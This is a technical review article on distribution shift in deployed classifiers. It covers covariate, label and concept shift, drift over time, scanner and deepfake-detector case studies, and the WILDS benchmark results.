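# Transfer Learning and Concept Drift in Deployed Classifiers

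## What does it mean for new data to be unlike the training set?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The input might be a photograph, a card payment, a patient's record or an email, and the classes might be "fraud" and "not fraud", or a thousand kinds of object. Developers gather examples whose correct class (the label) they already know, and a learning algorithm fits a rule that reproduces those labels as closely as possible. The developers then deploy the classifier, which means running it on new inputs whose labels nobody has yet.

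Researchers study what happens when new inputs differ from old ones mainly under two headings, transfer learning and concept drift. Transfer learning means using data or a model from one setting or task to help with another, as when a hospital adopts a classifier that a different hospital trained. Concept drift means a change over time in the process that produces the data, as when thieves change their methods after a fraud classifier has been trained, though some authors use the term more narrowly. In both situations, the classifier can do much worse in use than in its developers' tests.

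### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally set aside part of the labelled data before training and score the finished classifier on this held-out test set. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of examples that the classifier labels correctly. Using test accuracy to estimate accuracy on future inputs requires an assumption about the joint distribution, P(x, y), the probability of each combination of an input x and a label y. For card payments, P(x, y) determines both how common each sort of payment is and how often each sort is fraudulent. If the test examples and the future examples are independent draws from the same P(x, y), test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of future accuracy.

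Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions for the estimate to work. The test data must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them; the examples must be drawn independently from one distribution; and there must be enough of them. According to the chapter *Generalization in Classification* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the standard deviation of the measured error on n examples is at most √(0.25/n). Reducing one standard deviation to one percentage point therefore takes 2,500 examples, and reducing two standard deviations (roughly 95% confidence) to one percentage point takes 10,000. A stricter bound, valid for any finite sample, raises that figure to about 15,000.

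All of these numbers apply only to the distribution that the test set came from. A million more test cases from one hospital would give a precise estimate of the classifier's accuracy there, but no information about its accuracy at the next hospital. *Generalization*, the chapter on basic theory in the same textbook, Dive into Deep Learning, states that if the distribution may differ between training and use, we can conclude nothing about performance without some further assumption.

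A held-out test set also has any flaw that came from how the data was collected. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it used blood from university students for comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, even on held-out samples. But it could have done so without detecting any sign of the disease, because the students also differed from the patients in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption.

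Many classifiers output a score or a probability, which the user turns into a decision by setting a threshold. Accuracy measures only the decisions, but two other measures, AUC and calibration, describe how good the scores are. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk of a disease will turn out to have it.

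A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The AUCs were almost equal, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated the risks. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

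### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the P(x, y) of the training data and the P(x, y) that the classifier meets in use. That is too broad to act on. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which the pictures stay exactly as they were but every "cat" is henceforth a "dog" and the reverse. No inspection of the pictures could reveal the change. To get any further one has to say which part of the distribution moved, and there are two ways of splitting it into parts:

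P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x) = P(y) · P(x|y)

In the first split, P(x) is the mix of inputs and P(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input. In the second, P(y) is the frequency of each class and P(x|y) describes what the inputs within a class look like. The two products are always equal. Three named kinds of shift follow:

- Covariate shift: P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays the same. Developers train a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, and users show it cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat.
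- Label shift: P(y) changes and P(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but it causes the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift: P(y|x) changes. Psychiatrists revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so a patient who would have counted as a positive case no longer does.

Researchers have used these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that some require P(y|x) to stay fixed while another requires it to change. Their own definitions depend on whether x causes y or y causes x. In card fraud, in their account, the customer's behaviour determines the label, so the natural split is P(x)P(y|x) and covariate shift is possible. In diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so the natural split is P(y)P(x|y) and label shift (which they call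 prior probability shift) is possible. They use "concept shift" only when P(x) stays fixed or, in problems like diagnosis, when P(y) does. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, drop that restriction and prefer the name "semantic shift". The looser definition seems more useful, since real shifts usually change both factors at once.

The three kinds of shift overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(y|x) equals P(x|y)P(y)/P(x), so if a disease becomes rarer and its symptoms stay the same, the probability of disease given the symptoms also falls. This is a pure label shift if we factor the joint distribution as P(y)P(x|y), because only P(y) has changed, but both factors have changed if we write it as P(x)P(y|x). When people contrast concept shift with label shift, they use "concept shift" to mean a change in P(y|x) that isn't explained by a change in class frequencies.

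### A worked example

Suppose 20% of inputs are of kind A and 80% are of kind B. Positives make up 90% of A inputs and 5% of B inputs. The classifier labels every A positive and every B negative, which is the most accurate rule based on kind alone. Its accuracy is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 94%.

| Situation | Share of inputs that are A | Share of A that is positive | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
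| Training | 20% | 90% | 94% | 0.90 |
| Covariate shift | 80% | 90% | 91% | 0.85 |
| Concept shift | 20% | 40% | 84% | 0.77 |
| Both together | 80% | 40% | 51% | 0.63 |

How much the inputs visibly change does not indicate how much accuracy a classifier will lose. The covariate shift reverses the mix of inputs, which would be obvious in a plot, and lowers accuracy by three points. The concept shift lowers it by ten points, even though the inputs look the same as before.

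Overall accuracy is an average of the accuracy on A (90%) and on B (95%), weighted by how common each is. Covariate shift changes only the weights, so as long as every input is still an A or a B, accuracy cannot drop below 90%. Concept shift changes the accuracies being averaged, so overall accuracy can fall as low as zero, which would happen if all the A inputs became negative and all the B inputs positive. In this example, the covariate shift also leaves calibration intact. If the classifier gives A inputs a 90% probability of being positive and B inputs a 5% probability, both are still correct after the covariate shift, but after the concept shift the true probability for A is 40%.

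The floor is only as high as the classifier's accuracy on its worst kind of input, though, and it no longer holds if a kind C appears that was absent from training. So covariate shift can reduce accuracy a lot. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, trained a model on US census data from people aged 25 or under to predict whether a person has a job. It reached 66% accuracy on the general population, compared with 73% for a model fitted to more samples from all ages.

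In the last row of the table, the classifier loses 43 points when both shifts occur together, compared with 3 from covariate shift alone and 10 from concept shift alone. The combined loss is larger because the inputs that the classifier now gets wrong are also the common ones. How much of the loss is attributed to each shift depends on the order in which they are applied. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses a two-step formula that changes P(x) first and P(y|x) second, which here attributes 3 points to covariate shift and 40 to concept shift. Reversing the steps is equally correct and gives the same total, but attributes 10 points to concept shift and 33 to covariate shift.

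Cai and colleagues avoid choosing an order by comparing the old and new relationships on inputs that are common in both the old and new data. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new frequencies of an input, they give it a weight proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is large only where both are large. In the example, this shared mix is half A and half B. Moving from the old mix to the shared one under the old relationship accounts for 1.5 points of the drop, switching to the new relationship on the shared mix accounts for 25, and moving to the new mix accounts for the remaining 16.5. For real data, with thousands of possible inputs, they train a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and give the most weight to examples it cannot tell apart. The choice of shared mix is a convention, but they report that their qualitative conclusions depend little on it.

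Their main illustration also shows how P(y|x) can change even when no definition has changed. They trained the employment model on data from West Virginia, without education as an input, and applied it to Maryland. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the loss to a change in P(y|x). Marylanders are on average better educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same recorded features have different chances of being employed in the two states. When they added education to the inputs and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

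Missing variables of this sort may be usual in tabular data (data laid out as rows and columns, such as census records). Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same decomposition to census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of training and new settings, mostly different states or cities, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changes in P(y|x) accounted for over half of the fall in 87.2% of the pairs (the figure in the paper's introduction is 80%). Because the pairs include only large falls in accuracy, they don't show how often a change of place does no harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) enlarged the study in *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, revised in 2025 to cover 8 datasets, and again found changes in P(y|x) to be the most common. Liu and colleagues expect images and text to behave differently, since the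 pixels or words usually contain most of what a person needs to assign the label.

### When only the class frequencies change

Suppose a medical test has 90% sensitivity (it is positive for 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it is negative for 90% of people who do not). If 10% of patients have the disease, then out of 1,000 patients, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, and so do 90 of the 900 who are healthy. Half of the positive results are correct. If prevalence falls to 1% while the test and the disease stay the same, 9 of the 10 ill patients test positive, along with 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so only 9 of the 108 positive results, or about 8%, are correct.

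Accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a clinic that tracked only accuracy would not notice that the share of positive results that were correct had fallen from one in two to one in twelve. Calling everybody healthy would score 99% in the second case. *Machine learning in precision diabetes care and cardiovascular risk prediction* gives a screening example with even lower prevalence. About 0.55% of people in the community have type 1 diabetes, so even with 95% sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one in ten positive results would be correct.

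Accuracy holds steady in the first example only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives an example with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. When prevalence rises from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises from 85% to 89%, but the share of negative results that are correct falls from 89% to 47%. Label shift doesn't affect AUC, which compares a random positive with a random negative and so depends only on P(x|y). It does degrade calibration and any decision threshold that relied on it. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) documents both problems across 30 medical image classification tasks.

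Without labels, it can be impossible to tell which kind of shift has happened. In the medical test example, the share of patients who test positive falls from 18% to 10.8%. If the clinic assumes label shift, it will estimate that prevalence is now 1%. If it assumes covariate shift, so that a positive result still means a 50% chance of disease and a negative one a 1.2% chance, it will estimate about 6.5%. The test results are equally consistent with both assumptions. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) makes the general point that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the setting, such as whether the disease causes the inputs.

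Often neither explanation is right. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructive coronary artery disease that researchers developed on 5,677 patients, 31% of whom had the disease, and later tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, 44% of whom had it. If only the disease frequency had differed, the predicted risks would have been too low in Innsbruck, but they were too high. Something else must have differed between the two groups, unless the model was miscalibrated from the start.

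Factorizable joint shift is one attempt to allow for mixtures, and *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (2026) extends it from classes to numerical outcomes. The ratio of the new joint probability to the old one depends only on x under covariate shift and only on y under label shift. Factorizable joint shift lets the ratio be any function of x multiplied by any function of y, so it includes both as special cases. It excludes some changes, including the concept shift in the worked example. There, the ratio within B is 1 for both labels, so the function of y would have to take the same value for positives and negatives. The two ratios within A would then be equal, but they are 0.44 for positives (40% against 90%) and 6 for negatives (60% against 10%).

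## How does moving to a new domain differ from drifting over time?

Covariate, label and concept shift describe which part of a distribution changes, whatever the cause. Any of them can occur when a classifier is first used at a new hospital, or after five years at the hospital that trained it. Researchers have mostly studied these two situations separately, with different vocabularies and test datasets, though this separation may not have been necessary.

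### Domains, tasks and transfer learning

*Research Frontiers in Transfer Learning* (2019) restates the usual formal definitions, which come from a 2010 survey by Pan and Yang. A domain consists of a feature space (the set of all possible inputs, such as every image of a certain size) and a distribution P(x) over it. A task consists of a set of labels and the function that assigns them to inputs, or in statistical terms P(y|x). Transfer learning means using knowledge from a source domain and task to help learn the labelling function for a target that differs in domain, task, or both. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) extends this definition to several sources.

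Under these definitions, a hospital with older patients is a new domain with the same task, while a hospital that applies stricter diagnostic criteria to similar patients is the same domain with a new task. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) instead defines a domain by its input space, set of classes and probability distribution, so two domains differ if any of these differs. Transfer learning is then the general case, and domain adaptation is the special case in which only the probabilities change. This broader definition is easier to work with, because a new hospital counts as a new domain whether its patients, its criteria or both are different. But *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that transfer learning still has no standard technical definition.

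Transfer learning is a technique developers use, whereas concept drift is a change in the data. Transfer learning addresses failures caused by a difference between source and target, which many authors call domain shift. Developers also use it when nothing has failed, for instance when they have only 200 labelled X-rays and start from a network trained on everyday photographs. They can use it against drift too, by treating last year's model as the source and this year's data as the target.

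### Change over time

In symbols, concept drift in its broad sense means that Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pᵤ(x, y) for some times t and u. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) distinguishes four patterns, which a clinic's scanners can illustrate:

- Abrupt drift: the distribution changes all at once. The clinic upgrades the software on every scanner overnight.
- Incremental drift: the distribution moves smoothly from old to new. The scanners' detectors slowly lose sensitivity.
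- Gradual drift: for a while, some examples come from the old distribution and some from the new. The clinic replaces its scanners one at a time.
- Recurring drift: an old distribution comes back. The clinic sends a mobile scanner to the same villages every summer.

Incremental and gradual drift can look identical in a chart of averages, since average image brightness might climb steadily in both. But halfway through incremental drift, every image's brightness is between the old and new levels, while halfway through gradual drift, half the images are at the old level and half are at the new one.

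Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2016), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, replaced such verbal categories with measurements. Given any distance D between two distributions, they define four quantities. The magnitude of a drift between times t and u is D(Pₜ, Pᵤ), the distance between the starting and final distributions. Its duration is u − t. Its path length is the total distance covered on the way, found by dividing the period into ever smaller steps and adding the distances between successive steps. Its rate at a given moment is the distance covered per unit of time.

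The total variation distance is a convenient choice for D. It is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all combinations of input and label. For the A and B inputs in the worked example above, suppose the share of A rises from 20% in January to 80% in July, then returns to 20% by the next January. The magnitude from January to July is 0.6. The path length over the year is 1.2, so the average rate is 0.1 a month. The magnitude from January to January is zero, so comparing only those two months would miss the drift.

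By this measure, the covariate shift in the worked example has a magnitude of 0.6, and the more harmful concept shift has a magnitude of only 0.1. Accuracy is the probability of a single event (that the classifier is right), so it can't change by more than the total variation distance. The concept shift lowered accuracy by ten percentage points, the largest drop that a shift of magnitude 0.1 can cause.

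### What counts as concept drift?

Authors disagree about whether a change in P(x) alone counts as concept drift. Some use the term for any change over time in P(x, y), and distinguish real drift, where P(y|x) changes, from virtual drift, where P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017) follows this usage. Others use "concept drift" only for changes in P(y|x), as *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) does.

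Virtual and real drift have many other names. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) lists covariate drift, sampling shift, temporary drift and feature change as synonyms for virtual drift, and class drift, concept shift and conditional change as synonyms for real drift. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* adds "data drift" for virtual drift, and reports that some authors use "concept shift" for any abrupt change. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines real drift as a change in P(x|y), so its virtual drift, as written, is label shift. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) introduces concept drift as a change in the relationship between input and output, then a few lines later defines it as any change in the joint distribution. A company that buys a "concept drift" monitor should find out whether it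 tracks the inputs, the labels or both.

The argument for separating real from virtual drift is practical. According to *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods*, real drift makes the classifier's decision boundary obsolete, so the classifier must adapt, whereas virtual drift leaves the boundary unaffected. Both claims are only roughly true. Suppose the share of A inputs that are positive falls from 90% to 60%. This is real drift, and accuracy falls from 94% to 88%, but "positive" is still the best label for A, so no new decision rule based on kind alone would do better. In virtual drift, only P(x) changes, so the ideal boundary stays the same, but a trained classifier only approximates that boundary and may do so badly where it had few examples. If the new inputs fall mostly there, the classifier needs retraining even though no label has changed.

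The broad definition therefore seems preferable for deployed classifiers, with "concept shift" available for the cases where P(y|x) has changed.

### Two problems or one?

Domain shift and concept drift are both problems for deployed classifiers, but they typically differ in five ways.

| | New domain | Drift over time |
|---|---|---|
| Known in advance | That a change is coming, and usually where to | Often neither the date nor the direction |
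| Order of the data | None: separate batches | A stream in time order |
| The old distribution | Still exists at the source | May have gone for good, or may return |
| Labels | Staff can collect some before launch | Arrive after the predictions, sometimes years after |
| Usual remedy | Adapt once, or train on varied domains | Monitor, and update repeatedly |

A developer who moves a classifier to a second hospital can still collect more data from the first and compare the two hospitals' scans side by side. When data drifts over time, the developer can't go back and collect more of the old data, such as card payments from 2019. But if the old distribution is gone for good, it doesn't matter whether an updated model gets worse at old inputs. It does matter when one model serves both hospitals.

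Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of Machine Learning Advances on Data Change*, argue for merging the two fields into a single "data change" problem. They treat the data at time t as the source and the data at time t + w as the target, which makes concept drift a domain shift between two points in time. They also find that the two fields increasingly share methods, including continual learning (training a model on new data while limiting how much it forgets), regularization (here, penalizing large changes to the model) and ensembles (combining several models). Test-time adaptation came from research on domains, but it could belong to either field because it updates a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive in a stream.

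The reduction is correct, so any theorem about one source and one target also holds for two dates. But t and w must already be known, and in deployment much of the work is finding out when the data changed. Treating each pair of dates separately also discards their order. Five yearly datasets may show a trend that will continue into the sixth year, whereas five hospitals have no natural order from which to predict a sixth.

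According to Li and colleagues, studies of domain shift mostly use images, text and speech, while studies of drift lean towards tabular streams such as electricity prices or fifty years of weather records. So even though the two fields share methods, a method that works in one may never have been tested on the other's data.

### A hospital replaces its scanner

Replacing a scanner changes the images at a known place and on a known date, so it could count as either a new domain or drift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography classifier on 115,973 women screened by five British services in 2015 and 2016. The classifier would have recalled 10.9% of the women imaged on a newer Hologic machine for further tests, against 6.3% on an older machine from the same manufacturer.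 The two machines imaged different women, so the machine may not explain the whole gap. Here the machines are two domains in use at the same time, but a clinic that replaced the older one with the newer one would experience the change as abrupt drift.

Kelly and colleagues then ran the classifier silently at 12 London screening sites in 2023, with a threshold chosen using data from 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and new data, so the classifier still ranked women well and the threshold was the problem. After about two weeks the researchers reset the threshold, relying mainly on recall rates, and the classifier's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Waiting for complete outcomes would have been impractical, since follow-up in the retrospective study lasted 39 months.

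A classifier's performance can change even when the machine stays the same. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a classifier's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the mammography equipment. They set a separate threshold for each software version, with which the classifier would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancers had been found at screening. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports a similar benefit from setting a separate threshold for each of three devices, which cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

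The software upgrade that de Vries and colleagues studied was drift in the sense that it happened over time, but their remedy treated each software version as a domain. The remedy works only if the clinic knows which version it is running and has data from it. An upgrade is then a planned move to a known domain. If the manufacturer installs the upgrade without telling the team that runs the classifier, the same upgrade is drift that the team has to discover. This could easily happen in British clinics. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* examined 498 systems and found that settings varied between sites and that software versions changed over time, though it did not measure the effect on any classifier.

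### A seasonal pattern

Suppose 40% of patients who come to a clinic with a fever and a cough have flu in January, and 5% do in July. If a classifier's only inputs are the symptoms, P(y|x) changes twice a year. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* would classify this as recurring drift, but *Learning from Data Streams*, which requires drift to be "unforeseeable", would exclude it.

The two positions are closer than they seem because the answer depends on which inputs the classifier uses. If the developers add the month as an input, P(y|x) no longer changes. Only the mix of months changes, which is covariate shift, and this averages out over a full calendar year. A classifier trained on several complete years then has nothing to adapt to. The month has the same role here as education did in the employment example.

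Requiring drift to be unforeseeable makes sense when choosing a remedy, because a foreseeable change can be built into the model and does not need to be monitored. But it makes drift harder to measure, because two analysts with different expectations could disagree about whether the same data drifted. Seasonal changes are also only partly predictable. If flu arrives six weeks early or a new strain causes different symptoms, the month will not explain the change, which is drift under both definitions.

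### Deepfake detectors and new generators

A deepfake is an image or recording that a generative model has made or altered, and a detector is a classifier that labels images as real or fake. Each new generator is a new domain for the detector. Because generators are released one after another, they also cause drift in the images a deployed detector receives. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) tested six systems on 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and as many authentic ones. The share of fakes that the systems caught fell over the period, while the false alarm rate on real images stayed fairly stable.

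Fontana, Diko and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors had almost no ability to detect future fakes. They ordered six public datasets by release date, from 2018 to 2024, and simulated 80 months in which a detector received new batches of images every month, with the latest datasets most heavily represented. They tested 618 configurations, using four networks light enough for a phone and eight ways of updating them. At each release, they tested the detector on the datasets it had already seen and on those still to come.

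The average AUC on future datasets was between 0.47 and 0.57 for every combination of network, updating method and number of monthly batches. Detectors could still identify fakes from datasets they had trained on. The best updated detector reached 0.93 after seeing all six datasets, and a network trained on all six together reached 0.96.

Fontana and colleagues summarize the decline in a formula. The best AUC that any configuration achieved on the next dataset was 0.594, which is 0.094 above guessing. They then took the configurations that had reached an AUC of at least 0.75 in evaluation and compared their margin above guessing two releases ahead with their margin one release ahead. The ratio averaged 0.54. Combining the two numbers gives

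AUC after k further steps = 0.5 + 0.094 × 0.54ᵏ

which is 0.515 for k = 3. That figure, which they describe as random guessing within three time steps, is an extrapolation and not a measurement. The 0.54 is also shaky. It is an average of ratios, and since most detectors barely beat guessing on the next release, many of the denominators must have been close to zero. In any case, a best result of 0.594 on the very next dataset means that these detectors had little ability to lose.

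Their explanation is that each generator leaves a unique signature that does not carry over to others, but the datasets also differ in content. The first four consist mainly of faces, while the last two, COCOFake and CIFAKE, contain general scenes and objects. CIFAKE's fakes all came from the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, and some of COCOFake's came from the previous release of the same generator. The ceiling of 0.594 also applies to the step from COCOFake to CIFAKE, so detectors that had trained on Stable Diffusion images did little better than guess on other images from the same generator. A new signature cannot explain that result, but a difference in the content or format of the pictures could. That would be a change of domain that happened to coincide with a later date.

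In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) set out to show that detectors degrade over time but rejected the idea. Biswas tested a detector trained on face swaps, without updating it, on 21 generators dating from 2016 to 2024, and measured its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability that an image is fake and the observed frequency. Calibration error was somewhat larger on later generators, with a correlation of 0.30 between release date and error. But the detector's AUC, which Biswas calls its competence, was also lower on later generators (a correlation of −0.30), and AUC was almost perfectly correlated with calibration error (−0.98). After Biswas controlled for AUC, the correlation between date and error fell from 0.30 to 0.01.

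Controlling for AUC rules out only an effect of date on calibration that does not act through AUC. If newer generators are harder to detect, time still affects the classifier's competence, but the control hides that effect. Biswas also tested a setup closer to deployment, in which a calibration correction was fitted on familiar generators and then frozen. In that setup, the correlation with date was 0.36 both before and after controlling for AUC. It was not statistically significant, but with 21 generators the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.7, so a substantial effect remains possible.

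Biswas's results for individual generators are more informative about accuracy. Grouping them by kind of forgery and date gives these average AUCs, with the number of generators in brackets:

| Kind of forgery | 2016–2021 | 2022–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | 0.91 (3) | 0.90 (3) |
| Reenactment (animating a real face) | 0.70 (4) | 0.52 (2) |
| Entirely synthetic face | 0.70 (3) | 0.59 (6) |
| All | 0.76 (10) | 0.66 (11) |

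The detector was trained on face swaps, and on those it did as well against generators from 2023 as against those from 2020 and earlier. It did much worse on the other two kinds of forgery, even against the older generators. Part of the overall fall from 0.76 to 0.66 is because entirely synthetic faces make up more of the later group. Later generators do seem harder to detect within those two kinds, but the evidence is limited because there are only two to six generators for each kind in each period.

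A larger sample shows a clear effect of date. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grouped 67 generators by release date. A detector trained on Stable Diffusion v1.4 images had an AUC of 0.992 on generators from 2022 or earlier, 0.944 on those from 2024, 0.882 on those from the second half of 2025 and 0.788 on those from 2026. Their own detector is not trained on labelled fakes. It uses a pretrained model that represents images and text in the same space, and measures how far an image lies in the direction from descriptions of real images towards descriptions of AI-generated ones. The AUC of one version fell only from 0.993 to 0.924 between the earliest and latest groups, even though its underlying model was released in April 2025, before the newest generators.

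The 2026 group contains only five generators, and some of the loss may come from the test images. One evaluation set of recent fakes consists mostly of text layouts, half of them altered and upscaled, and the trained detector's AUC on that set is 0.615. Still, losing 20 points over roughly four years is much less severe than falling to chance after three releases. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) also found no such collapse. On 14 generators released after December 2024, its five detectors had average AUCs between 0.83 and 0.93, compared with 0.82 to 0.96 on all 33 generators in the test.

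Newer generators can be easier to detect than older ones. In *LLMTrace* (2025), a study of AI-written text, one detector's F1 score (which combines the share of AI passages it finds with the share of its flags that are correct) was about 0.11 higher for each later year of generator release. This is probably because the older generators in the test were small open models of a kind rare in the detector's training data, while the newer commercial ones resembled what it had trained on. Release date therefore seems to matter mainly because it tracks how much a generator's output differs from the training data, and that difference usually, but not always, grows with time.

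For testing, however, the order of release does matter. Many benchmarks hold out some generators and train on the rest, regardless of date, so a detector may be trained on a 2024 generator and then tested on one from 2019. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) argues for training on older generators and testing on newer ones. This order matches real use, since most of the generators a deployed detector has not seen do not exist yet. The paper uses AI-GenBench, which presents 36 generators from 2017 to 2024 in historical order.

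## How much accuracy is lost when a classifier moves to a new domain?

If a classifier's accuracy falls from 93% at the hospitals it learned from to 70% at a new one, the move may not account for the whole 23-point drop. The new hospital's images may be harder to classify, in which case a classifier trained there would also have scored below 93%.

### Separating the cost of the move from the difficulty of the target

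Write A(S→T) for the accuracy of a classifier trained on source S and tested on target T. Adding and subtracting A(T→T), the accuracy of a classifier both trained and tested on the target, splits the usual measure of the loss into two parts:

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The first bracket is how much harder the target is than the source. The second is the accuracy lost by training on the source instead of the target, and better transfer could recover only this part. If the target is easier than the source, the first bracket is negative and the raw drop understates the loss from training on the source.

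*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of detecting heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Farmers in some regions grow wheat more densely, and crowded heads are harder to detect wherever the detector was trained. In another example, difficulty seems to explain the whole difference in performance. Koh and colleagues trained models to predict whether pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. The models did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others, and training specifically on the worst-served groups and locations did not help. The researchers concluded that the data for those groups was noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

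A(T→T), the accuracy of a model trained and tested on the target, is rarely available. A fair comparison needs about as many labelled examples from the target as from the source, and a developer who had them would not need to transfer anything. Koh and colleagues never had enough to train on the target alone. Where they could, they trained on a mixture of source and target data and tested on the target. Such a model has to fit both domains, so it may be less accurate on the target than a model trained only on target data, and the comparison would then understate the accuracy lost in the move. For other datasets they used the ordinary comparison with accuracy on held-out source data, which is fair only if source and target are about equally hard.

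### The WILDS results

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets in which every example is labeled with its domain, such as a hospital, camera or region. Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which models trained in the standard way lost a lot of accuracy, and left out several real shifts that did little harm, including many of those they tried on Amazon and Yelp reviews. Their figures therefore illustrate large losses and can't be used to estimate how often such losses occur.

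**Tumour slides.** The classifier decides whether the centre of a small square patch from a lymph node slide contains breast cancer that has spread. Half of the patches do, so guessing scores 50%. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals, ten from each. A network trained on patches from three of the hospitals scored 93.2% on held-out patches from those three and 70.3% on patches from a hospital it wasn't trained on.

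Two choices probably enlarge this gap. The held-out patches came from the same slides as the training patches, so the 93.2% does not measure how well the network would do on a new patient at a familiar hospital. Koh and colleagues also picked the fifth hospital for testing because its slides looked the most different. At the fourth hospital the network scored 84.9%, although they had used that hospital to decide when to stop training. But much of the loss at the fifth hospital comes from the move. When they added one of its ten slides to the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

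Six years later, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the standard training and confirmed the result, measuring 96.6% accuracy at the three training hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth and 67.3% at the fifth.

Ecologists use camera traps, which take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from 243 of these cameras and tested it on 48 others. The classifier chooses among 182 classes, nearly all of them animal species, with one class for "empty". Their main score, macro F1, is the average of the F1 scores for each species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. It was 47.0 out of 100 for new days at the training cameras and 31.0 at new cameras.

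Ordinary accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. A park that mainly counts common animals might hardly notice the drop, but a park monitoring an endangered species would notice the effects of the move. Koh and colleagues divided the cameras at random, so the new ones should be no harder on average than the old. They expect the gap to remain when the classifier is compared with a model trained on the new cameras, but they did not run that comparison.

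One classifier sorts satellite images into 62 kinds of building or land use. Its score is its accuracy in whichever of five world regions it does worst. All five regions appear in training, but the test images come from later years. The score was 58.3% on held-out images from the training years and 32.3% on the later images, a drop of 26 points. A model trained on the same number of images, half of them from the later period, scored 48.6% on the later images. The shift therefore accounts for about 16 points of the drop, and the other 10 may be because the later images are harder to classify.

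The raw drop in worst-region accuracy compares two different regions, Europe in the training years and Africa in the later years. Accuracy in Africa fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, while Asia, Europe and the Americas lost only three to six points. A shortage of African training images can't fully explain this, since Oceania also had few and still scored 59.1% on later images. Koh and colleagues suggest that Africa may have changed more over the period and may have less in common with the well-photographed regions.

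Scores in new domains have risen a lot since then. For the camera and satellite tasks, the table gives the best result for each from the comparison of recent methods in *Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026). For the tumour slides, it gives the highest score on Wizwand's leaderboard page, *Tumor detection on CAMELYON17-WILDS (test)*. That score dates from 2022 and may no longer be the record.

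| Task | Comparison score, 2020 | New domain, 2020 | New domain, best later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides (accuracy) | 93.2% | 70.3% | 91.4% |
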